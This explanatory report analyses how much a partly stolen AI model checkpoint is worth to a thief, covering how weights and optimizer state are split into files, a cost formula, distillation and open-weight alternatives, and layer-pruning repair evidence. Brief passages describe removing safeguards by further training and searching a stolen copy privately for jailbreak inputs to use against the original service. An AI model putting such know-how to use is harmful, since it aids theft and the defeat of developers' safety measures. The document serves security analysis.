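# How much a partly stolen AI model checkpoint is worth to a thief

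## What a checkpoint contains and how it is divided into files

A checkpoint is the set of files that holds an AI model at one moment of its training or deployment. Most of its bytes are weights (also called parameters), the numbers that the model learned in training. Developers guard these files closely because anyone with a complete copy can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's reach. A theft may succeed only in part. An intruder may lose access halfway through the transfer, reach only some of the storage, or find a copy saved long before the model was finished. Investigators then have to judge how much what was stolen is worth to the thief. That depends first on what the missing files held, and therefore on the structure of the model and how the software divided it into files.

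### The parts of the model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a long sequence of similar layers. Text enters as tokens, which are numbered pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each number into a vector, a list of up to several thousand values. The vectors then pass through the layers. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers. Each layer has attention weights, which mix information between positions in the text, and feed-forward weights, which work on each position separately by widening the vector, applying a simple non-linear function and narrowing it again. After the last layer, an output head turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token. Some smaller models use a single table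 as both embedding and output head.

The layers communicate through a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) writes the step as

h_{i+1} = h_i + f_i(h_i)

where h_i is the state of the stream before the i-th attention or feed-forward part, and f_i(h_i) is what that part computes. The final state is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added. If a layer is missing, its terms drop out of the sum, but the stream still has the right width for the next layer, which is why a model with a gap in it can run at all. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that the stream grows in magnitude with depth, so that any one layer's share of it shrinks.

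Some newer models do not use the plain sum. *Kimi K3*, the model card of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a design called Attention Residuals, in which learned weights determine how much each earlier contribution counts. Those weights always add up to one, so losing a layer in such a model also shifts the weights on all the others.

In most of the largest models, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of hundreds of small parallel networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2.7 Code*, the page for another Moonshot model, lists one trillion parameters and 61 layers, 60 of which have 384 experts each. The router picks eight experts per token, and one additional expert processes every token. The vector in the stream has 7,168 values, and each expert works at a width of 2,048. With three matrices per expert, that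 makes about 44 million weights per expert, 16.9 billion per layer and 1.01 trillion over the 60 layers, so the experts make up almost the entire model. A router of the usual form needs only one row of 7,168 numbers for each expert, or 2.75 million per layer.

The parameters of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b are also unevenly divided. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion parameters, of which 114.71 billion are feed-forward weights, 0.96 billion are attention weights, and 1.16 billion are in the embedding table and output head combined. Each token uses all of the attention weights but only a few of the feed-forward experts, so a file's size is a poor guide to its share of the computation.

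### The files beside the weights

Weights alone are long arrays of numbers. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the documentation for the most widely used library for open models, explains how they become a working program. A configuration file gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar settings. A code file defines the operations inside each layer. The library uses both files to build a model of the right shape, filled with random values, and then replaces those values with the stored weights. To run the model on text, the user also needs the tokenizer, the table and rules that turn text into the numbered pieces the model takes as input.

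When the weights fill several files, an index lists which file holds each tensor (a named array of numbers, such as a matrix). The index can be long. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* records an export of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as 46 files with 35,020 named tensors. The weight files also contain much of this information. In the common *Safetensors* format, every file opens with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, so anyone with a single file can tell what it contains.

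The files other than the weights take up very little space. In the file list of Kimi K2.7 Code, the index is 23.6 MB, the tokenizer's vocabulary 2.8 MB, the main code files 78.6 kB and 53 kB, and the configuration 5.42 kB. Everything except the weights and illustrations totals about 27 MB, compared with 595 GB for the weights. An alarm triggered by large transfers would therefore detect the theft of the weights but not of the smaller files, and a thief may have the smaller files even if a log shows only the large transfer.

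Files like these, with the weights, make an inference checkpoint: what a machine needs to run the model and nothing more. A training checkpoint has to let an interrupted training run continue as if nothing had happened, and so it holds much more. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the manual of a library for large training runs, lists its contents:

- the weights and the optimizer state, spread over many files
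- the training state, meaning the step count, the number of samples used so far and the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the full configuration of the run
- the tokenizer, unless the user switches this off
- the position of each data loader in the training data
- metadata for checking and reassembling the whole

The optimizer state is the bulky item. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights at each training step, and the usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, an average of recent gradients (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error), and v, an average of their squares. It then changes the weight W by the rule

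W ← W − η · m / (√v + ε)

with η the learning rate and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training would continue badly without m and v, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) accordingly treats them as something that a training checkpoint cannot omit. Running the finished model requires neither.

### The arithmetic for a trillion parameters

Modern training does its main calculations with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights so that very small updates are not lost to rounding. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. The total is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' figure of at least seven times for a full checkpoint. For a model of one trillion parameters,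 the 16-bit weights take 2 terabytes and the total is 14 terabytes.

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Training checkpoint, total | 14 | 14 TB |

Checkpoint size depends on the developer's choices of numerical precision and optimizer. The first Kimi K2, also a trillion parameters, took up 958.52 GB, or about one byte per parameter (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Kimi K2.7 Code stores its experts in 4-bit numbers and takes up 595 GB. The much larger Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB at similar precision (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The size of a training checkpoint also depends on the optimizer. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer, which in its standard form keeps one average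 instead of two for most weights. That would bring the total closer to 10 bytes per parameter than 14.

Suppose the network logs of a company with a trillion-parameter model show 2 TB of outbound data. That is exactly the size of the complete model in 16-bit form. It is also the size of more than three complete copies of a 4-bit version, so a 600 GB transfer could have been enough to lose the whole model. If the data came from a training checkpoint, 2 TB would be a seventh of it, and the value of the stolen data would depend heavily on which part was taken.

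Sun and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the 16-bit weights sit in a single consolidated file, ready for use, while each processor writes its own piece of the optimizer state. A thief who took the consolidated file has the whole model. A thief who took 2 TB of the optimizer files has a sixth of the weights, because those files include a 32-bit copy of them. Taking all of the optimizer files would yield every weight, at higher precision than anyone needs to run the model. In NVIDIA's format, where weights and optimizer state share the same files, an even sample of 2 TB would yield about a seventh of the weights. Some formats store each of Adam's averages in a separate file, so 2 TB taken from a checkpoint in one of those formats might contain no weights. A thief who took 14 percent of a checkpoint could therefore have all of the model, part of it, or none of it.

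### How the files divide the model

The number of missing files is just as ambiguous unless one knows how the weights are divided among the files. If a thief got seven eighths of the weights, for example, it would matter which eighth was missing.

The simplest layout puts whole layers in each file. Kimi K2.7 Code comes in 64 weight files, and 60 of them are 9.81 GB each, which is consistent with one file for each of the 60 layers with experts. (A layer's experts need 8.5 GB at 4 bits, and the attention weights, the shared expert and the scaling factors for the 4-bit numbers can account for the rest.) A thief missing one of these files would lack only that layer, and a thief missing an eighth of the checkpoint would lack seven or eight layers. Another file is 4.7 GB, very close to what the embedding table and the output head would together need in 16-bit numbers. If it does hold them, a thief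 without it would have every layer but lack the parts that take in text and produce it, even though the file is less than 1 percent of the total.

Software often splits a checkpoint by file size, regardless of where layers begin and end. By default, the Hugging Face library splits any checkpoint larger than 50 GB into files of up to that size, so a 61-layer model with 2 TB of weights would fill about 40 files, each holding about a layer and a half. Ma's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3* lists 163 weight files for the 61-layer DeepSeek-V3. A single layer of that model generally spans two or three files, so losing one file removes only some of the layer's matrices. The index or the headers of the surviving files will show which matrices are missing.

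Running one model on several processors at once produces a different layout. In tensor parallelism, Han and colleagues explain, the software divides individual matrices among the processors, so that each processor holds a slice of every layer. The published files of Grok 2, a 2024 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, are divided this way. xAI's *Grok 2* page describes 42 files, about 500 GB in total, prepared for eight processors. huihui-ai's *grok-2*, an outside developer's script, rebuilds each matrix by joining its eight pieces along set dimensions. The usual scheme splits the matrices between attention heads (the parallel units into which attention divides its work) and between the units of the feed-forward part. With eight processors, a thief who is missing one processor's files is therefore missing an eighth of the heads and an eighth of the feed-forward units in every layer.

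Models with experts can also be divided by expert. Yu's *Inference code for DeepSeek models* gives the settings for preparing a model with 384 experts for eight processors, which puts 48 experts from each layer into each file. Losing one file removes those 48 experts from every layer and leaves the other 336 whole. Such conversions usually also split the large attention matrices across the files and copy small parts, such as the router, into all eight, so a missing file takes some attention weights with it but not the only copy of the router.

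The optimizer state is often laid out without regard to the model's structure. Sun and colleagues describe how the training software flattens all parameters into two long lists, one for biases and normalization weights and one for everything else, and divides each list evenly among the processors. A shard (one of the files that make up the checkpoint) is then a run of numbers that may begin in the middle of one matrix and end in the middle of another. Nothing in the shard marks where a new matrix starts, and the shapes needed to separate the matrices are in other files. If the software flattens the whole model before dividing it, losing one of eight shards mostly removes a stretch of neighboring layers. If it flattens and divides each matrix separately, the loss removes a strip from every matrix in the model, much as with slices. To make these files separable by layer, Sun and colleagues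 had to regroup the parameters before training began, from two lists to 35 for a 16-layer model.

Large training runs combine several of these divisions. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors a block of consecutive layers, and tensor parallelism slices every matrix within the group. With 16 blocks and eight slices, one processor handles an eighth of each matrix in a sixteenth of the layers. That is 1/128 of the model, or about 110 GB of a 14 TB training checkpoint. The files on disk may be divided differently. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes a way of saving that spreads the writing over all processors, regardless of what each one held during training. Whoever has the files can also load them under a different division from the one used to save them, as NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* documents.

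Investigators also need to establish how many copies of the checkpoint existed and where they were stored. Training systems increasingly keep recent checkpoints close to the processors as well as in central storage, because nearby copies load faster after a crash. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each machine keeps its own shard in memory and sends a copy to a neighbor in the same rack, while complete checkpoints move to remote storage less often. An intruder on one machine would therefore find that machine's shard and a neighbor's. Many of the files stored near the processors would be differential checkpoints, which record only the changes since the last full save. A thief cannot rebuild the weights from them without that full save.

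## What it means for stolen weights to be worth something

A thief who gets part of a model can pay to repair it, or can ignore it and obtain a model some other way. The stolen part is worth something only if repairing it is cheaper. For a stolen part S and a target quality q, such as a score on tests of the work the thief has in mind, its worth is

W(S, q) = max(0, A(q) − R(S, q))

R(S, q) is the residual cost, which is what the thief must still spend to turn S into a model of quality q. A(q) is the cost of the thief's cheapest alternative for reaching the same quality without S. Worth never falls below zero, because the thief can delete files that turn out to be useless. The formula leaves out the cost of the break-in because the thief has already paid it by the time anyone investigates.

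The alternatives include training a similar model from scratch, downloading a free one, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, usually bought through the developer's paid service. The thief can also do without a model and lose the money it would have brought in, so A(q) cannot exceed that amount, however much the original training cost.

### The excludability ratio

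The closest published measure comes from Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They consider a model that many strangers train together over the internet, each holding only a few layers, and that pays its contributors by selling access. The scheme fails if one participant can cheaply assemble a private copy. To measure the danger, they define an excludability ratio

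E = C(M′) / C(M)

where C(M) is the compute needed to train the original model and C(M′) is the compute needed to produce an equally good one with whatever a participant managed to collect. A ratio near zero means that copying is almost free, and a ratio of one means that the collected parts save nothing. In their tests the ratio did not fall below 0.6, though those tests used a model of only one billion parameters, put together from layers saved at incompatible moments.

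If the thief's only alternative is to repeat the original training, and compute is the only cost, then worth follows from the ratio as W = (1 − E) × C(M). Neither condition is safe to assume. The ratio always uses the original training run as its baseline, but many thieves have a cheaper alternative.

The ratio also leaves out research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a group that tracks AI progress, notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported spending $5.6 million on the final run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure excluded earlier research, and analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A complete set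 of weights spares the thief both the experiments and the final run. A thief who has to repeat most of the run still needs a training recipe that works, so they may save a smaller share of the total than the ratio suggests.

### One fragment, four alternatives

Suppose the original run cost $500 million and the thief must repeat 60 percent of it. The residual cost is $300 million. If the thief's only alternative is to do the whole run, the fragment is worth $200 million.

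Now suppose the thief can distill the model instead. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold, though it calls this estimate weak. A fivefold saving would bring the cost of the training run down to $100 million. The training data would add little to this. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's price as $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so 100 billion tokens from Opus would cost about $2 million. Distillation would then cost $102 million in total, so a fragment that needs $300 million of repairs would be worth nothing.

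A third option is to wait until someone releases a free model of the same quality. If that takes three months and each month without the model costs the thief $20 million, waiting costs $60 million. If an existing free model is good enough, the thief pays only for the machines to run it, which the stolen model would also need. The table adds a second fragment, for which the thief must repeat only 5 percent of the training.

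| Best alternative | Its cost | Worth if 60% must be repeated | Worth if 5% must be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole run | $500M | $200M | $475M |
| Distill through the paid service | $102M | 0 | $77M |
| Wait three months for a free model | $60M | 0 | $35M |
| Use today's best free model | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, a fragment beats distillation only if the thief can repair it for less than about a fifth of the original cost, and beats waiting only if the repair costs less than about an eighth of it. Repairs also take time, so R should include the cost of that delay if the thief is in a hurry.

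The first row does not hold for long either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the $500 million run would cost $250 million eight months later, which is less than the repair costs today. The repair would become cheaper too, but probably more slowly, because the thief has to keep the stolen model's architecture.

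### How good the alternatives were in late 2026

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

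The size of the gap depends on the kind of work and the type of test. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap averaged four months on a general index in the first months of 2026, but in October open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what a thief would notice in use. If the thief in the example had to wait seven months instead of three, the cost of waiting would rise from $60 million to $140 million. The fragment that needs 5 percent of the training would then be worth $115 million compared with waiting, and the fragment that needs 60 percent would still be worth nothing.

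All of these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the thief stole an unreleased model, the wait for a free equivalent would be longer by that model's lead over the public closed models.

Sources disagree more about distillation. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. It credits distillation with much shorter development times and lower training costs. Lambert is more skeptical in *How distillation is used today*, arguing that distillation matters most for giving a model its first reasoning habits and that some of the reported campaigns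 involved too few samples to have had much effect.

The value of stolen weights depends on which abilities the thief wants. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter student model trained on its outputs scored 94.3 percent. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the student scored 62.1 percent. So training on a model's outputs, known as distillation, would be a good alternative to stealing the weights for a thief who wanted a mathematics model, but a poorer one for a thief who wanted broad knowledge.

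Distilling a model through its paid service is also getting harder. Developers hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models write before answering, because that text makes the best training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of defense. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company's internal attacks recovered protected reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone running stolen weights can read all of the reasoning. Better defenses at the paid service therefore raise A(q), and so the value of a stolen copy.

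Measures that block distillation could also widen the open-weight gap. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model on which Kimi K3.1 Pro is based. If the agencies are right, the free alternative is partly a product of distillation, and blocking distillation would weaken it.

### Uses that need a working model and uses that do not

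A thief may want to run the model, remove its safeguards, continue its training, sell it, use it to attack the original, or learn how its developer built it. A fragment is more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

To run the model, a thief needs all the parts that matter, or a repair good enough to replace any that are missing. A thief with a complete copy needs only two more things, according to an earlier report from RAND, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues work (RAND, 2024). One is computing power, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

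Removing the safeguards, usually by briefly training the model further on examples of compliance, also requires a working model. A thief can't rely on the paid service for this, because the developer can refuse requests and close accounts, but could retrain an open-weight model in the same way. The stolen model therefore adds only its advantage in ability over the open-weight model. For a thief interested in hacking, that advantage is the six or seven months that Epoch AI measured.

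A thief can continue training from a fragment, and repairing the fragment is a form of continued training. The fragment's worth for this purpose depends on how much training the surviving weights save compared with starting from random weights.

A thief who wanted to attack the original model would use the copy to search for inputs that get past the safeguards, working on private machines where the developer cannot see the attempts, and then send the successful inputs to the real service. An unrepaired fragment helps little, but a rough repair may be enough, because an attack that works on one model often works on a closely related one. For this purpose, the copy's resemblance to the original matters more than its test scores. An unrelated open-weight model with the same scores is therefore a worse alternative than the table suggests, and even a badly damaged copy could be worth having.

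Learning the model's design requires the least of the checkpoint. One complete layer and the header of its file show most of how the other layers are designed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. They study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which they divide into insights about training (including the architecture), improving a trained model, and running it efficiently. Weights show the architecture fairly directly, but reveal much less about how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed. The run configuration and learning-rate schedule in a training checkpoint come closer to a recipe for training the model, so a thief who only wants to learn the design could find a few small files worth more than a terabyte of weights.

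Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the "immediate, deployable capability" of a weight file with the "generative advantage" of an insight, which the thief can apply to successive models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions well. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. The thief needs compute, data and engineers to use the technique, and the advantage ends when others publish or rediscover it, which may take weeks or years. The formula still applies if A is what the thief would have to spend to find the technique independently.

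A thief can sell a working model or a fragment of one. But the buyer would judge its value the same way a thief would, and has no reason to pay more than it would save them.

### Would even complete weights bring in much?

RAND's case for guarding weights starts from what they cost to make. Weights combine the results of compute, data and research that a thief would otherwise have to pay for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal and, by its author's account, hastily written blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief would gain as much as these costs imply. Banerjee considers three ways to profit and finds a problem with each.

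Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model would not be profitable, because a thief such as the Russian state has too few processors and too small a business to match OpenAI's prices. If the model was unreleased, the developer could release it and charge less than the thief, although Banerjee concedes in a footnote that corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer down. The developer could also recognize its own model on a public service, for example by training it in advance to react to a secret phrase. RAND's argument does not really contradict this, since it concerns private use, which requires no customers.

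A stronger reply is that some customers cannot buy from the developer. The US agencies describe a gray market of proxies, known as transfer stations, that Chinese companies use to get around American firms' regional restrictions. A thief serving such customers would compete with the gray market rather than OpenAI. Serving them would still take a lot of processors, so Banerjee's point holds for poorly equipped thieves but is weaker for a state with large data centers.

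Banerjee next claims that a rival can learn little from weights beyond the architecture. He allows an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, which might repeat them when asked. One reader of the post replied that frontier models probably do not contain such secrets and might not reveal them if they did, but that the saved files could reveal useful details of the architecture and perhaps some of the training data. The work on algorithmic insights mostly supports Banerjee, because it places the valuable knowledge in code, documents and people's heads. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too, which is a good reason for investigators to look beyond the weight files. If only a fragment of the weights was stolen, the exception hardly matters, because the thief cannot run the model to question it.

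Resale is the remaining way to profit. Banerjee thinks another state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts the price would hold when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind and the buyer could neither sell access profitably nor learn much. The measurements bear most directly on the premise that open-weight models are that close behind. The three-month gap on a general index supports it, but the longer gaps in cybersecurity and on private tests count against it, and those would matter to an intelligence service looking for a hacking tool.

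Banerjee says these doubts don't apply to several motives for theft. A thief might remove the safeguards to build weapons or run mass surveillance, or publish the weights for ideological reasons. A country that is behind in AI might steal an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and Banerjee imagines one that makes it five times faster.

RAND and Banerjee disagree mainly about A in the formula. RAND compares the theft with repeating the training, and Banerjee compares it with what is free or for sale. Banerjee's comparison is better for most purposes when the model is already on the market, since few thieves would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to reproduce something they could nearly match for much less. It fails for an unreleased model, which has no service to distill and no open-weight equivalent. The thief can then only train a model, wait, or do without, so RAND's figures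 become relevant again.

### The same fragment in two hands

Suppose a state with 100,000 processors and a criminal group with 32 processors in four servers both hold the fragment that needs $300 million of further training. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that training would take 150 million processor-hours, or about nine weeks for the state and more than 500 years for the criminals.

The fragment's worth to the state depends on the state's alternatives. Training from scratch would take the same cluster about 15 weeks, so the theft would save the state six weeks and $200 million. If the state could instead distill the model for $102 million, the theft would save it nothing. A large cluster makes both repair and the alternatives feasible, so a well-equipped thief may have little use for a badly damaged copy.

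The theft does not save the criminals $500 million, because they could never have trained such a model. Their realistic alternative is an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At 4 bits each, these take up about 1.5 TB and would fill one or two large servers, which would strain the criminals' equipment but is within their reach. For some crimes, a free model is already enough. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

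Say that a model as good as the original would earn the group $5 million more than the free one. Then A is at most $5 million, R is $300 million, and the fragment is worth nothing to them as a tool. If the missing part were so small that $50,000 would repair it, the same group would gain nearly the whole $5 million. (Its victims could lose far more than that, which a severity rating has to count separately.)

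The criminals can still sell the fragment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point about insights, which a thief without the means to use them may pass to someone who can. For the fragment that needs $300 million, the most the state should pay is $200 million, or nothing if it can distill. A fragment is therefore worth to a weak thief the greater of its value in use and the price a stronger buyer would offer, so investigators who trace a theft to a small group need to ask who its customers might be. The price would probably be well below the buyer's saving, because a fragment is hard to verify. A buyer can test a complete model by asking it questions, but a fragment that does not run is hard to tell from random numbers in files of the right shape, and the buyer might have to pay for much of the repair before finding out whether it is real.

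## Missing layers

The cost of repairing a stolen fragment depends on what is missing from it. The simplest case is a fragment missing whole layers. Many published experiments come close to this case because engineers delete layers to make models smaller and faster, a practice called layer pruning. The experiments measure how well a model works without some of its layers, and how much of the lost performance a short round of further training, known as healing, restores. None was designed to study theft, which limits how far the results apply to it.

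### How much damage a gap does

A model can skip a missing layer because each layer only adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) points out that if those outputs were independent of one another, losing a few of many layers would hardly change the sum. But each layer computes its output from the sum so far, so the layers after a gap also receive different input than they did in training.

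The damage is small if the missing layers barely changed the stream anyway. Gromov and colleagues measured this as the angle between the stream as it enters a block of n layers, x_ℓ, and as it leaves the block, x_{ℓ+n}:

d = (1/π) · arccos( x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n} / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖) )

The value is 0 if the block leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns the vector by a right angle. In most of the seven models measured, blocks of deep layers turned the vector least. Blocks that included the last layer were an exception and turned it the most or nearly the most. Position also matters because a gap disturbs every layer after it, so a gap near the start affects more layers than one near the end.

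Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked more closely at Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the later layers' work very little, and it had almost no effect on how the model processed the tokens that came afterwards. The prediction of the current token, however, depended on the late layers about as much as on the early ones. A late gap therefore leaves most of the computation intact but removes work that the answer needs. (They used only ten mathematics problems for most of these measurements, though they found similar patterns in other models.)

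### Skipping, patching and healing

Someone with an incomplete model can skip the gap, put a simple substitute in it, or train the surviving weights to work without the missing ones. Skipping is free. The usual substitute is a single matrix that imitates the combined effect of the missing layers, and Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, show how to compute the best one. Let X_pre be the stream as it enters the gap, for a sample of text, and X_post the stream as it leaves the same layers in the intact model. They choose the matrix W that minimizes

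‖X_pre W − X_post‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, which a computer solves directly, without training. Thirty-two passages of 2,048 tokens each were enough. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average score on nine multiple-choice tests and its perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and a value of 8.5 corresponds to choosing among 8.5 equally likely tokens.

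| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.8% | 8.5 |
| 7 layers skipped | 42.6% | 2,398 |
| 7 layers replaced by a matrix | 60.0% | 27.8 |
| 11 layers skipped | 44.7% | 5,828 |
| 11 layers replaced by a matrix | 53.9% | 74.0 |

Five of the nine tests offer four options and the other four offer two, so guessing would score about 36 percent on average. The model with seven layers skipped was only 6 or 7 points better than guessing, and the matrix restored about three quarters of the intact model's lead. The matrix helped much less when Qwen3-14B was missing 13 of its 40 layers, raising the average score from 42.7 to 44.8 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the intact model.

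A thief cannot do this calculation because it requires X_post, the output of the missing layers, which only someone who has those layers can record. Yun and colleagues list the need for the original model as a limitation, but it is a minor one for an engineer pruning a model, who starts with a complete copy. A thief could still put a matrix in place of the missing layers and train it on ordinary text, but that is a form of healing. The relevant evidence for a theft is therefore how much performance remains when the missing layers are skipped and how much of the loss healing can restore.

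### What healing restores

Healing restores a model's ability to pick out a right answer much more easily than its ability to work one out. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then healed each on a single processor with 50,000 to 90,000 examples. They ran classification tests, which check which answer on a list the model rates as most probable, and generative tests, in which the model has to write a worked solution, a program or a summary.

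The best healed version of Llama 3.1 8B on classification tasks averaged 91 percent of the intact model's scores. The best version on generative tasks averaged 63 percent on those tasks and 90 percent on classification. Both versions were trained on answers that the intact model had written, which worked much better than public training data.

Shrestha and colleagues then made conditions as favorable as they could for one skill, measured by GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They had the intact model write eight solutions to each practice problem in the collection, then trained all of the damaged model's weights on nearly all of the roughly 60,000 solutions.

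| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K after healing | Intact | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 65.2% | 89.4% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 51.5% | 79.3% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 11.3% | 46.1% | 25% |

Healing helped a lot here, since Llama had scored 0.9 percent and Qwen 2.1 percent beforehand. But none of the three models came close to its original score, even with training material from the same collection as the test.

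Damaged models fail partly because they make mistakes in basic operations. One pruned model set up an egg-counting problem correctly and then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. To test arithmetic separately, Shrestha and colleagues asked for the answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need no long solution, and scored only the first token. Accuracy fell to an average of 29 percent after pruning, and healing brought Llama back to 50 percent, compared with 60 before pruning. The healed models' programs had similar faults, such as unmatched parentheses and undefined variables. Small errors like these add up in long solutions. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

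Gromov and colleagues had found the same split in a larger model. Llama-2-70B kept most of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, until they had removed 40 to 50 percent of its layers, then fell to the level of guessing. On GSM8K, removing any layers lowered the score. MMLU scores held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so the length of the answer does not explain the difference.

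More training helps, but no one has shown how much is enough. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B from which NVIDIA had removed half the layers. NVIDIA had then trained it on about 94 billion tokens, with the intact model as its teacher. That is about 0.6 percent of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1. After a little more healing, the model scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, which is 49 percent of the original score, and kept 34 percent of the original score on a programming test. These results are not a ceiling, since NVIDIA reported stronger ones after several additional stages of training, including some on mathematics and code. Shrestha and colleagues treat this case as suggestive only.

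Small models used as agents, which have to operate other software, can fail after losing only a few layers. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed two of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its score on function calling, which means writing a correct command for another program, fell from 54 percent to zero. The table shows retention before healing, and after healing on one million and 4.48 million tokens.

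| Llama 3.2 1B, 2 of 16 layers removed | Before healing | 1M tokens | 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 38% | 58% |

Dhoka and colleagues found that average retention across the six abilities they tested reached 82 percent after one million tokens of training and 86 percent after 4.48 million, counting any score above the original as 100 percent. These are tiny amounts of training, and some of the runs were small enough for a laptop. The three other small models in the study also recovered mathematics slowly, reaching only 29 to 37 percent after the longer training. The researchers could not predict the final recovery from short trial runs, because a skill that recovers slowly looks the same early on as one that will never recover. Investigators who use a brief test to estimate how much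 training a thief would need to repair a model would have the same problem.

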